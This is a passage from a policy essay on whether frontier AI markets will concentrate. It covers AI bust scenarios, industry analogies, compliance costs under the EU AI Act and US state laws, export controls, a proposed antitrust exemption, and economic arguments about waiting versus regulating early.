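A crash could change the market faster than either of these trends. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the ones the railroads went through could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to Fortune (2026), railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at nearly 5% of American GDP in the early 1870s.

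Investors had taken comfort in large technology companies paying for much of the AI boom out of their own profits. That protection may be weakening. West (2026) told a Senate committee in June that AI infrastructure increasingly relies on complex and opaque financing.

Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects a crash closer to the fibre-optic bust of the late 1990s, with heavy losses for investors and cheap assets for utilities and infrastructure funds. The two predictions are compatible because they concern different layers of the industry. A utility might buy a data centre and its power supply, but it has little use for a model developer. The most likely buyers of a failing developer are the cloud companies, which have the cash and the computing power. They made their deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.ai during a boom, and in a bust they could buy larger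 developers at lower prices.

Open-weight models would limit the damage. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests they could be the "stranded assets" of this boom, which later firms could build on. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it if its developer goes bankrupt, whereas a bankrupt railroad's track needed a new owner. But nobody would be obliged to train the next version, so these models would lose value as the frontier advanced.

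### Which earlier industry does each layer resemble?

| Layer | Closest earlier case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American cars, where the largest firms gained most from research | Some of the largest customers design their own chips |
| Cloud | Cloud computing before the AI boom | Specialist newcomers, and much higher spending |
| Models | Engineered seed traits | Rivals can copy within months, and patents matter little |
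| Applications | Internet access providers in the late 1990s | No legal right to use the layer below |

Seeds are the most useful comparison for AI models. In both industries, a few companies lead a research race and have absorbed some of the start-ups. The generic version of Monsanto's first engineered soybean did little to reduce concentration in the seed market because most farmers had already moved to newer traits. Open-weight models could have just as little effect if customers always want the newest model. But the generic soybean arrived almost two decades after the original went on sale, whereas AI developers have about six months before imitators catch up. Imitators that arrive so soon can still compete for most of the market, so competition should be stronger in AI models than in seeds, even if the number of leading companies is similar.

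Application firms resemble the early internet providers because they depend on much larger companies that can also compete with them. But the FCC guaranteed internet providers access to telephone lines, while an application firm depends on whatever contract a model developer offers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns of a repeat of the internet's later history, in which large technology companies benefited from open standards and then built closed services on top of them. Unlike most early internet providers, however, application firms can choose among several suppliers, and they can fall back on open-weight models if the others raise prices or cut them off.

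## The rules frontier AI already has and whom they favour

Governments have already set many early rules for frontier AI, including restrictions on chip exports, special duties for developers of the largest models, and a voluntary safety agreement with six leading companies. Congress is also considering an antitrust exemption. None of these measures is meant to change how many firms compete, but neither were safety tests for pesticides, and companies left that industry as testing costs rose.

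Most of the rules so far act in two of the five ways, by adding a fixed cost or setting a standard. Neither the United States nor the EU caps the number of developers, although American export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can buy. Few rules give newcomers access to something they need. Nobody has created a new property right in AI models, but the antitrust exemption could have a similar effect by helping leading developers stop rivals from copying them.

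### Duties that start above a threshold

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2025. Every developer that offers one in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also prepare technical documentation, though most open-weight developers are exempt from this requirement.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 and similar models qualify (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), and the European Commission can also designate others. Developers must test these models for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. A company that adapts someone else's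 model normally takes on a developer's responsibilities only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, so few application firms are affected.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Week in AI Governance* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had committed to it, as had much smaller developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The smaller firms may have wanted to reassure European customers, but their signatures suggest they could afford to comply.

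American states chose a higher threshold than the EU. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have additional duties, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the cut-off. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue avoids the additional duties.

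New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. It originally differed from California's law in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states coordinated their laws, and finds that together the laws are surprisingly close to the EU's approach.

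Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the consultancy KPMG thinks the laws could become a national standard in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) expect that California's current choices, including which companies to cover, will guide how the state manages AI risks for years. Each state that copies California's definitions makes them more convenient for the next state to adopt, much as each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

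The state laws leave developers a lot of freedom because each company writes its own safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audits could reduce this freedom if auditors judge other developers by the methods of the largest companies.

### What compliance costs

Few published studies estimate what these laws cost a frontier developer. The closest is a 2021 study of high-risk AI products, such as hiring software, done for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and several consultancies. It estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The upper setup figure was worth about $400,000 at the time.

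Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities probably costs much more, so the table also includes a deliberately high figure of $10 million. The table uses the formula N = √(S/F) and keeps market size, S, constant.

| Sunk cost without the rule | Example | Fall in number of firms if compliance costs $400,000 | Fall if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Final training run of DeepSeek's V3 | 4% | 42% |
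| $100 million | GPT-4 | 0.2% | 5% |
| $1 billion | Rough estimate for GPT-5 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Compliance costs at the frontier are therefore too small to explain much of the market's structure. If a market had room for exactly four developers with costs of $1 billion each, it would lose one if compliance cost each developer about $780 million more, though a developer that was barely breaking even could leave sooner.

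The same $10 million would be a serious barrier for a developer with a $5 million budget, which is a good reason to exempt small developers. The formula leaves out delay, which may have cost seed developers more than the tests themselves. It also leaves out customers' reactions. When Europe's privacy law took effect, websites dropped small vendors and kept Google, although most of that effect faded within a year.

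### A voluntary accord with six companies

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Officials reviewed the testing framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but did not publish it. Smaller developers objected, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that critics thought Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

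Secrecy may be a bigger barrier here than cost. A company that has seen the framework can prepare for the tests, while a newcomer has to guess what they involve.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

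| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

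Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The accord has no size cut-off and applies only to the companies that signed it, so it costs newcomers and other open-weight developers nothing directly. But the signers will have a large say in what the first audits cover. If federal agencies or large customers later expect the same audit from every supplier, the six signers will have helped set a standard for their competitors. FedRAMP, the government's security certification for cloud services, favoured established providers in a similar way.

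The government has also intervened in individual releases. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a law. Such regulation probably also favours large companies. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, but a start-up with one product and no contacts in Washington might have waited longer and suffered more.

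### Chips and Chinese models

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the restrictions by sorting all countries into three tiers. Caputo explains that close allies could buy freely, most other countries could import 50,000 advanced chips a year unless their buyers met strict security requirements, and adversaries such as China could buy effectively none. The Trump administration withdrew the tiers that May, before companies had to comply. It kept the controls on China but has since allowed some sales of chips less powerful than Nvidia's best.

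These controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips, which makes it harder for them to train the largest models and leaves American developers with fewer rivals at the frontier. DeepSeek still built V3, and may have found cheaper methods because chips were scarce. Chinese developers also release many of the best open-weight models, so limiting their chips could reduce the supply of free models worldwide.

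Other rules restrict models by where they come from, not by their size or safety. Texas, New York and several other states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and members of Congress have proposed similar limits for federal agencies and contractors. As long as these rules cover only government work, most application firms can ignore them. A wider ban would raise costs for start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models and help companies that sell alternatives, including American open-weight developers.

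### Public help for newcomers

Rules that make entry cheaper are rarer. California's law also created a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million, to subsidize computing for firms that work with large models. That is less than 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, too little to create a new frontier developer, but it could pay for many firms to adapt existing models.

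*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies such policies in a mathematical model where one developer supplies two competing application firms, which pay to adapt the developer's AI model with their own data. Computing subsidies help customers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Rules that make prices easier to compare help only when those costs are high. Rules that make firms compete on quality always help customers, but they move profit from the application firms to the developer. The result is theoretical and assumes only one developer, so it offers little evidence about entry at the frontier, but it does suggest that a rule meant to help application firms can end up benefiting their supplier.

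### The proposed antitrust exemption

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and say that antitrust law makes it risky for them to cooperate against it. In July 2026 the senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

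- **Sharing information.** Companies could exchange information and help about serious security risks. These include AI that helps people build weapons, AI that escapes human control, and theft or distillation by countries such as China.
- **Coordinated delays.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model to reduce such a risk. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but would not need its approval.

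Companies of any size could use the bill's exemption. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that a company that delays a release alone loses ground to its rivals, and that limiting access alone achieves little if Chinese developers can distil a competitor's model instead. The people who wrote the article also developed an earlier version of the proposal. Congress passed a similar exemption for cybersecurity information in 2015. The article also argues that the bill would help start-ups, which can't afford long legal reviews. The main forum for cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum, currently has no start-up members.

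The bill would require companies to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose, which should rule out an obvious cartel. But its safeguards are weaker for delays than for information sharing. The list of things it does not permit, such as price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts, applies only to information sharing. The notices about delays would stay secret. If companies proved a genuine safety purpose, the Justice Department could stop a delay only by showing that it was likely to increase security risks, not by showing that it harmed competition.

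Opponents doubt the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of having already illegally agreed to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Other critics think the exemption is unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debates whether existing law can already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption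 to defense bill*, but the issue remains unsettled.

The "moat" argument is only partly right. If the leaders agree to slow down, outsiders get more time to catch up, but cooperation against distillation slows the followers. The director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that the American lead had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months, partly because of distillation. If cooperation restored a 15-month lead, the leading developers could charge premium prices for about three times as long before an open-weight equivalent appeared. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to stay competitive mainly because imitation is fast, and the bill would slow it. The extra security may justify making customers pay premium prices for longer.

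| Rule | Size cut-off | How it acts | Likely effect on entrants | Likely effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the heavier duties | Fixed cost and standard | Small below the cut-off | Lighter duties, but only below the cut-off |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Fixed cost and standard | Very small until they grow large | Same duties as other developers |
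| White House accord | None; six companies signed | Standard | None yet, but audits could become a condition of doing business | Same |
| Chip export controls | Based on the chip's power | Cap on a key input | Fewer Chinese rivals for firms elsewhere | Holds back the Chinese ones |
| Limits on Chinese models | None; based on origin | Excludes some suppliers | Fewer cheap models to build on | Helps American ones |
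| Antitrust exemption (proposed) | None | Lets rivals cooperate, including against copying | Delays help them; limits on distillation don't | Harder to keep up with the leaders |

### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Critics of AI regulation argue that leading companies support rules their rivals can't afford to follow. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, compares AI with medicines, where he thinks costly trials and slow FDA reviews have protected established companies from competition. He adds that some government interventions in the telegraph industry strengthened the dominant firm, Western Union. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta complained New York's bill would place unworkable burdens on small developers.

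Alex Bores, a New York legislator, answered that the bill would apply only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training. Defenders also argue that complying costs very little compared with training. Brookings notes that much of California's law legally requires practices that major companies already claim to follow. On this view, the law makes competition fairer because a large company can no longer save money by skipping safety work that its rivals do.

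The defenders have the better argument about the laws passed so far. Small developers are usually exempt, and complying costs a large one a small fraction of its training budget. The comparison with medicines is weak because even the smallest drug company has to run trials, and a new drug costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Frazier himself is more positive about disclosure and thinks California's law helps inform customers. The companies also don't divide as the critics would predict. Meta is one of the richest developers, yet it opposed New York's bill and refused to sign the EU's code.

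The critics have a stronger case about rules that the leading companies would write themselves. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told the president that a national regulator was a bad idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart also point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and works under a federal agency. An AI body without that supervision could let the largest developers set the tests for everyone else. AT&T and Verisign both helped write the terms that governed them, and benefited from the result.

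The defenders' argument also depends on the thresholds staying where they are. A legislature responding to an accident might lower them or add expensive tests, and small developers would then lose their protection.

### Thresholds that may miss newer methods

Caputo questions whether training scale is the right thing to measure at all. The thresholds date from a period when developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretraining had three features that made it easy to regulate:

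1. It needed so many chips that only a few companies could afford it, and governments could track the chips.
2. Researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the amount of data and computing power that went into it.
3. The companies involved were large, so the burden of regulation fell on those best able to bear it.

Developers now get some of their gains in ways other than adding training compute, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This takes computing power when the model is used, not when it is trained, so it does not count toward a training threshold. A model could become much more capable without crossing the threshold, and more companies could reach the frontier by different routes. Caputo expects regulators to have trouble keeping track of those companies.

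The EU's threshold for training compute covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek's V3, which is the better model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 3 × 10²⁴ for V3.

Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limit because developers were running out of good text, but pretraining continued to improve in 2026. Lawmakers have also dealt with some of the problem he raised. California's definition also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But neither law's threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions, so his main objection still stands.

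A fixed threshold can also become too low. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost $12.5 million in four years, and much smaller companies will be able to train models above the threshold. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary burdens on relatively harmless models.

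A threshold that misses capable new models helps entrants but leaves the risks unregulated, while one that catches ordinary models hurts competition by putting the fixed cost on the firms least able to pay it. Caputo recommends more transparency, more expertise inside government, and closer monitoring of data, new methods and the computing power used to run models. California's revenue cut-off protects small firms even if the state's computing threshold becomes outdated, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model avoid the heaviest duties.

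## Whether waiting preserves options

Critics of new AI laws often argue that governments can regulate later if they need to. This argument draws on the economic idea of option value, the benefit of waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to reverse.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for land that people could preserve or develop. Suppose a government could flood a valley for a dam. The dam will turn out to be worth 100 or 20, with equal chances, and the untouched valley is worth 50. If the government has to decide now, it should build, because the dam is worth 60 on average. If it can wait until it knows the dam's value, it will build only if that value is 100. It then gets 100 or 50, an average of 75, so learning the dam's value before deciding is worth 15.

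In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies that could invest now or later. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two theories have the same mathematical form. But Traeger (2014) found in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that they measure different things. Arrow and Fisher's option value is the value of learning, which is 15 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck subtract what is lost by waiting, so if the dam would have earned 5 in the meantime, waiting gains only 10. A regulator needs the net figure, because harm can continue while it waits. Fisher also points out that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

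Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this reasoning to AI bills. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He argues that a regulator has the right to act but no obligation to, like a company that can choose when to build a factory. In his view, a new law reduces that flexibility, so its benefits must outweigh the loss. He says waiting does not leave AI unregulated, because more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents already bear on it, as do consumer protection and discrimination law. He accepts that companies dislike the legal uncertainty, but thinks hasty state laws would be worse.

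The comparison with finance is imperfect because someone who holds an option on a share knows in advance what they will pay, while a regulator who waits has no guarantee of what a rule will cost to impose later. If an industry concentrates while the government waits, the leading firms will have more money for lawyers and lobbyists, and more customers will depend on them. The same rule will then cost more to impose and be less likely to work.

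The theory can also support either waiting or regulating early. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy and the benefits at stake may both be irreversible. Rinehart treats regulation as the irreversible choice, because laws are hard to repeal. Someone who worries about concentration can treat a concentrated market as the irreversible outcome, and an early rule as the way to prevent it. The earlier cases give Rinehart some support, since rules without an end date often lasted for decades, but a government can reduce this risk by setting an end date.

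### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a historian of science, described the problem with waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to decide how. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become visible only as companies deploy it widely and it becomes part of economic life, so the process that informs regulators also makes the technology harder for them to control.

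Politics can make this worse. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a blog that opposes heavy regulation, points out that people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones. They will probably resist rules that take those tools away.

Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily, rather than early regulation of everything. By that standard, the early laboratory guidelines for genetic engineering were a good rule, because the NIH could rewrite them without a new law, while the .com contract was a bad one. For digital markets, *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, similarly recommends relying more on broad principles and guidance, because overly detailed rules can lock in existing technologies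 and business models.

### A model in which governments can wait

Beraja and Buera make the most careful argument that governments can wait to act against concentration. Their model has small firms, which have high costs for each unit they produce, and large firms, which have low ones. The industry develops as follows:

1. Small firms enter. Each pays a fixed cost every year in return for its current profit and a chance of becoming large.
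2. At random, a small firm discovers how to produce at scale and becomes large. In one numerical example, each small firm has about a 2% chance of this every year.
3. Each success makes the market less attractive to the remaining small firms. Some leave at once, and others hold on in the hope that their rivals will give up first.
4. Eventually there are as many large firms as the market can support. The last small firms leave, and nobody new enters.

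If large firms have no cost advantage, the number of firms stays the same, so there is no shakeout. If their advantage is enormous, small firms earn almost nothing and stay only for the chance of becoming large.

Suppose the market would end up with two large firms, but society would be better off with three. The government can pay part of the small firms' fixed costs. This payment represents any policy that helps small firms survive, such as making the leaders share data or open their infrastructure.

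Now suppose that a small firm earns nothing, spends 1 a year to compete and has a 2% chance each year of becoming large. It will keep trying if success is worth at least 50, because 2% of 50 is 1. If being the second large firm is worth 60 and being the third is worth only 40, small firms enter and keep trying without help until one becomes the second large firm, and then the rest quit. A subsidy of 0.2 a year from then on would cover the gap between the cost of 1 and the expected gain of 0.8, so small firms would keep trying until one became the third large firm. An earlier subsidy would only have paid them for what they were already doing.

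Late intervention is enough when large firms have a very big cost advantage. In one of Beraja and Buera's numerical examples, it is already enough when small firms' unit costs are twice those of large firms. When they are 1.7 times as high, the government should spend more at the start than at the end. The conclusion can thus reverse over a fairly small range of costs, and regulators would find those costs hard to measure in a young industry.

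The model also implies that concentration does not always justify early intervention, because each additional firm adds its own fixed cost and a market can reach the best number of firms on its own.

### Why firms have to believe the promise

Waiting works in this model only if firms believe that the government will act later. In the example, the prospect of a third large firm reduces the value of being the second, perhaps from 60 to 45. Since 2% of 45 is 0.9, small firms would no longer enter at the start. The government can solve this by promising a later subsidy well above 0.2, so that firms expect to gain something even if a rival becomes the second large firm before they do.

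But when the time comes, 0.2 is enough to keep small firms competing, so the government can save money by breaking its promise. If firms expect this, the government also has to subsidize them early, although Beraja and Buera find that most of the support should still come late.

The promise matters even more if a large firm can drive out small ones, as Southern Bell did by pricing below cost. If the government cannot stop this with antitrust law, it has to help small firms as soon as the first firm becomes large. A believable threat to help them might be enough, because a large firm would gain nothing by attacking rivals that the government was ready to rescue.

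In practice, governments find such promises hard to keep. The American rules that made telephone companies lease their lines to rivals lasted less than ten years before the courts and the FCC cut them back. A future government may also have different priorities, or be closer to the leading firms.

The basic version of the model also assumes that a small firm has the same chance of success whenever it enters, and that large firms do not build up loyal customers who would find it hard to leave. Klepper's figures for tyres and televisions suggest that late entrants did much worse than early ones, and cloud customers rarely switch. Both patterns make late intervention harder than it is in the model.

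### Are AI industries the kind that can wait?

Beraja and Buera use the gap in size between large and small firms as a sign of which case applies. They sorted venture-backed American firms into 155 digital and AI industries, such as machine learning, consumer payments and short-term rentals. In each industry, they divided the size of a firm at the 90th percentile by that of a firm at the 10th. The median ratio was about 40, and more than 80% of industries had a ratio above 35. In the car industry, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked. They conclude that governments can wait longer in most digital and AI industries than they could have in cars.

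The difference between 40 and 33 is too small to support much, because the two figures come from different kinds of data:

- **Size.** Beraja and Buera measured car makers by the number of cars they sold and digital firms by their number of employees. The two measures are comparable only if output rises in proportion to staff, which is an odd assumption in a study of economies of scale.
- **Bands.** The data sort digital firms into only five size bands, and each firm counts as the midpoint of its band. A firm in the band from 101 to 250 employees is about 32 times the size of one in the smallest band. A firm in the next band up is more than 900 times the size.
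- **Missing car makers.** The car data include about 55 firms at the peak, compared with about 275 in a fuller list. Most of the missing firms were small, so the true ratio for cars was probably higher than 33.
- **Missing AI developers.** The data cover firms with venture funding, so an AI division inside an established company may not appear as a separate firm.

The comparison also doesn't show that regulating cars could have waited. Beraja and Buera say that their model is too simple for precise estimates and is meant only to give a sense of the magnitudes. Their theory is more useful here than their data because it implies that regulators should check whether small AI developers can earn a living now or survive only on the hope of becoming leaders.

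### What waiting costs

Suppose an early rule costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100 that has a 30% chance of happening. The government could instead wait to see whether the harm appears and then pay 20 for a remedy that works with probability q. Waiting costs nothing in the 70% of cases without harm. In the others, the government pays 20 and suffers the harm if the remedy fails. The expected cost of waiting is

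0.3 × (20 + 100 × (1 − q))

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Early rule | 10 |
| Wait, with a remedy that always works (q = 1) | 6 |
| Wait, with q = 0.87 | about 10 |
| Wait, with q = 0.6 | 18 |
| Spend 2 on preparation, then wait with q = 0.95 | 9.5 |

Waiting is better than the early rule only if the late remedy works at least 87% of the time. Preparation can make waiting slightly better, but if spending 2 raised q to 0.9 instead of 0.95, the total would be 11, and the early rule would be better.

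The result also depends on the chance of harm and how quickly the remedy takes effect. With q at 0.6, the expected cost of waiting is 60 times the chance of harm, so waiting is better if that chance is below about 17%. If a fifth of the harm happens before the remedy takes effect, the expected cost is 12 even if the remedy always works.

An early rule can also do lasting damage, perhaps by keeping out firms that never return. If there is a one in five chance of damage worth 30, the rule's expected cost rises from 10 to 16, and waiting is better whenever q is above two thirds. People who favour waiting mostly have this kind of damage in mind, which people who favour acting early tend to leave out.

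### How often late remedies work

The earlier cases give a rough idea of q. Late remedies brought competitors into telephone equipment, long-distance calls, mobile service, domain name registration and, in Britain and France, broadband over leased lines. They increased competition much less when the government freed Bell's patents for use in telephone equipment, when Congress opened American local telephone lines in 1996, and when officials tried to lower the price of .com names. Five successes out of eight would put q at about 0.6.

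Eight cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the count includes only remedies that governments tried. If a government never acts, q is zero. Some of the successes also came decades late, and customers paid more in the meantime.

Frontier AI may be harder to open to competition later than mobile service and domain names were. In those cases, an earlier rule or contract had kept competitors out, so the government could let them in by changing it. If the market for AI models becomes concentrated because they are expensive to train, there may be no such rule or contract to change. A remedy would have a better chance among firms that build applications, since a government could require model developers to sell to them on fair terms.

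Antitrust enforcement also has a poor record in other digital markets. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the competition economist Caffarra (2024) argues that more than ten years of European antitrust cases barely affected how the largest platforms behave. The cases took a very long time, and some ended in settlements with only minor commitments. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect new rules to break up the power of companies that already own the chips, data and cloud services. Rules against discrimination might still stop those companies from extending their power into applications.

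Defenders of waiting have several good replies. Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), a set of reflections by the firm's consultants, accepts that a market that had tipped to a company for the wrong reasons would be extremely difficult to correct. But the consultants think regulators could still require interoperability. They also argue that investigations need not be slow, because authorities can impose temporary measures while a case continues. In their view, the failure to act early against the first digital platforms shows nothing about the damage that acting too early might do.

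The chance of harm may also be lower in AI than in telephones or cloud computing. If imitators keep catching up within six months, as Goldstein and Salib expect, a lasting monopoly is less likely, and waiting may be better than an early rule even if q is 0.6. This is the best reply, but it depends on imitation staying fast, and the proposed antitrust exemption would slow imitation.

Rinehart argues that existing law can deal with problems as they arise, but this is only partly true for market power. Caffarra points out that European competition law usually requires proof that a company already has significant market power and has used it illegally. That proof will be hard to find while AI is young and several firms are competing. Competition law therefore becomes usable at about the time remedies become difficult, as Collingridge would have expected.

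### Preparing without regulating

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend generously on the ability to regulate well later. They focus mainly on safety and national security, but much of their argument also applies to market structure.

Their case rests on lead times. It takes years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If governments start only once the danger is obvious, they will be too late. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that governments:

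- require developers to report on their models and protect employees who disclose risks;
- pay for independent audits and government testing;
- hire more technical experts than current rules require;
- help developers protect their models from theft.

They believe the cost to companies would be tiny. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They consider the cost to taxpayers almost irrelevant, since even a small chance of improving the outcome would justify it.

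The worked example supports them up to a point. Each increase of ten percentage points in q saves 3, so preparation that costs 2 is better than simply waiting if it raises q by about seven points. To beat the early rule, it has to raise q to at least 0.93. That would be hard to achieve, because late remedies often fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge. The Commerce Department could not set .com prices, the British cloud regulator settled for voluntary commitments, and AT&T fought the 1974 case for eight years. Experts and reports would not have solved these problems, so governments also need legal powers that they can use quickly.

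Winter and Bullock suggest one such power, a conditional rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Such a rule could also help with the problem Beraja and Buera raise, that firms may not believe promises of later regulation. For instance, Congress could pass a law now requiring any developer with more than half the market for two years to sell access to its models on equal terms. Firms would have a reason to believe this promise, because breaking it would require a new law.

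A fixed trigger can become outdated, however. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have missed DeepSeek's much cheaper V3, released months later. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. That would keep the rule current but weaken the promise, because a later government could tell the agency to move the trigger.

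Waiting can destroy options when it takes the form of a ban on regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ban of up to ten years on state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws soon. Such a ban is an early rule that is hard to undo, so people who value flexibility should be wary of it.

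Critics of the proposal worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures gather information and do not let officials control companies, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They also argue against relying on private standards, because a group of companies may write better rules than a government would but cannot force a reckless company to follow them.

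These replies are reasonable for testing and reporting but weaker for audits, which could become a fixed cost for small developers. Preparation preserves competition only if its rules exempt small firms or stay cheap to follow.

### Slowing adoption while learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use the same reasoning about irreversible choices to reach a very different policy. They ask whether society should hold back adoption while it learns about the harm, whereas Rinehart wants governments to hold back rules while companies adopt AI.

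In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will occur. In their numerical example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, the chance falls to about 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

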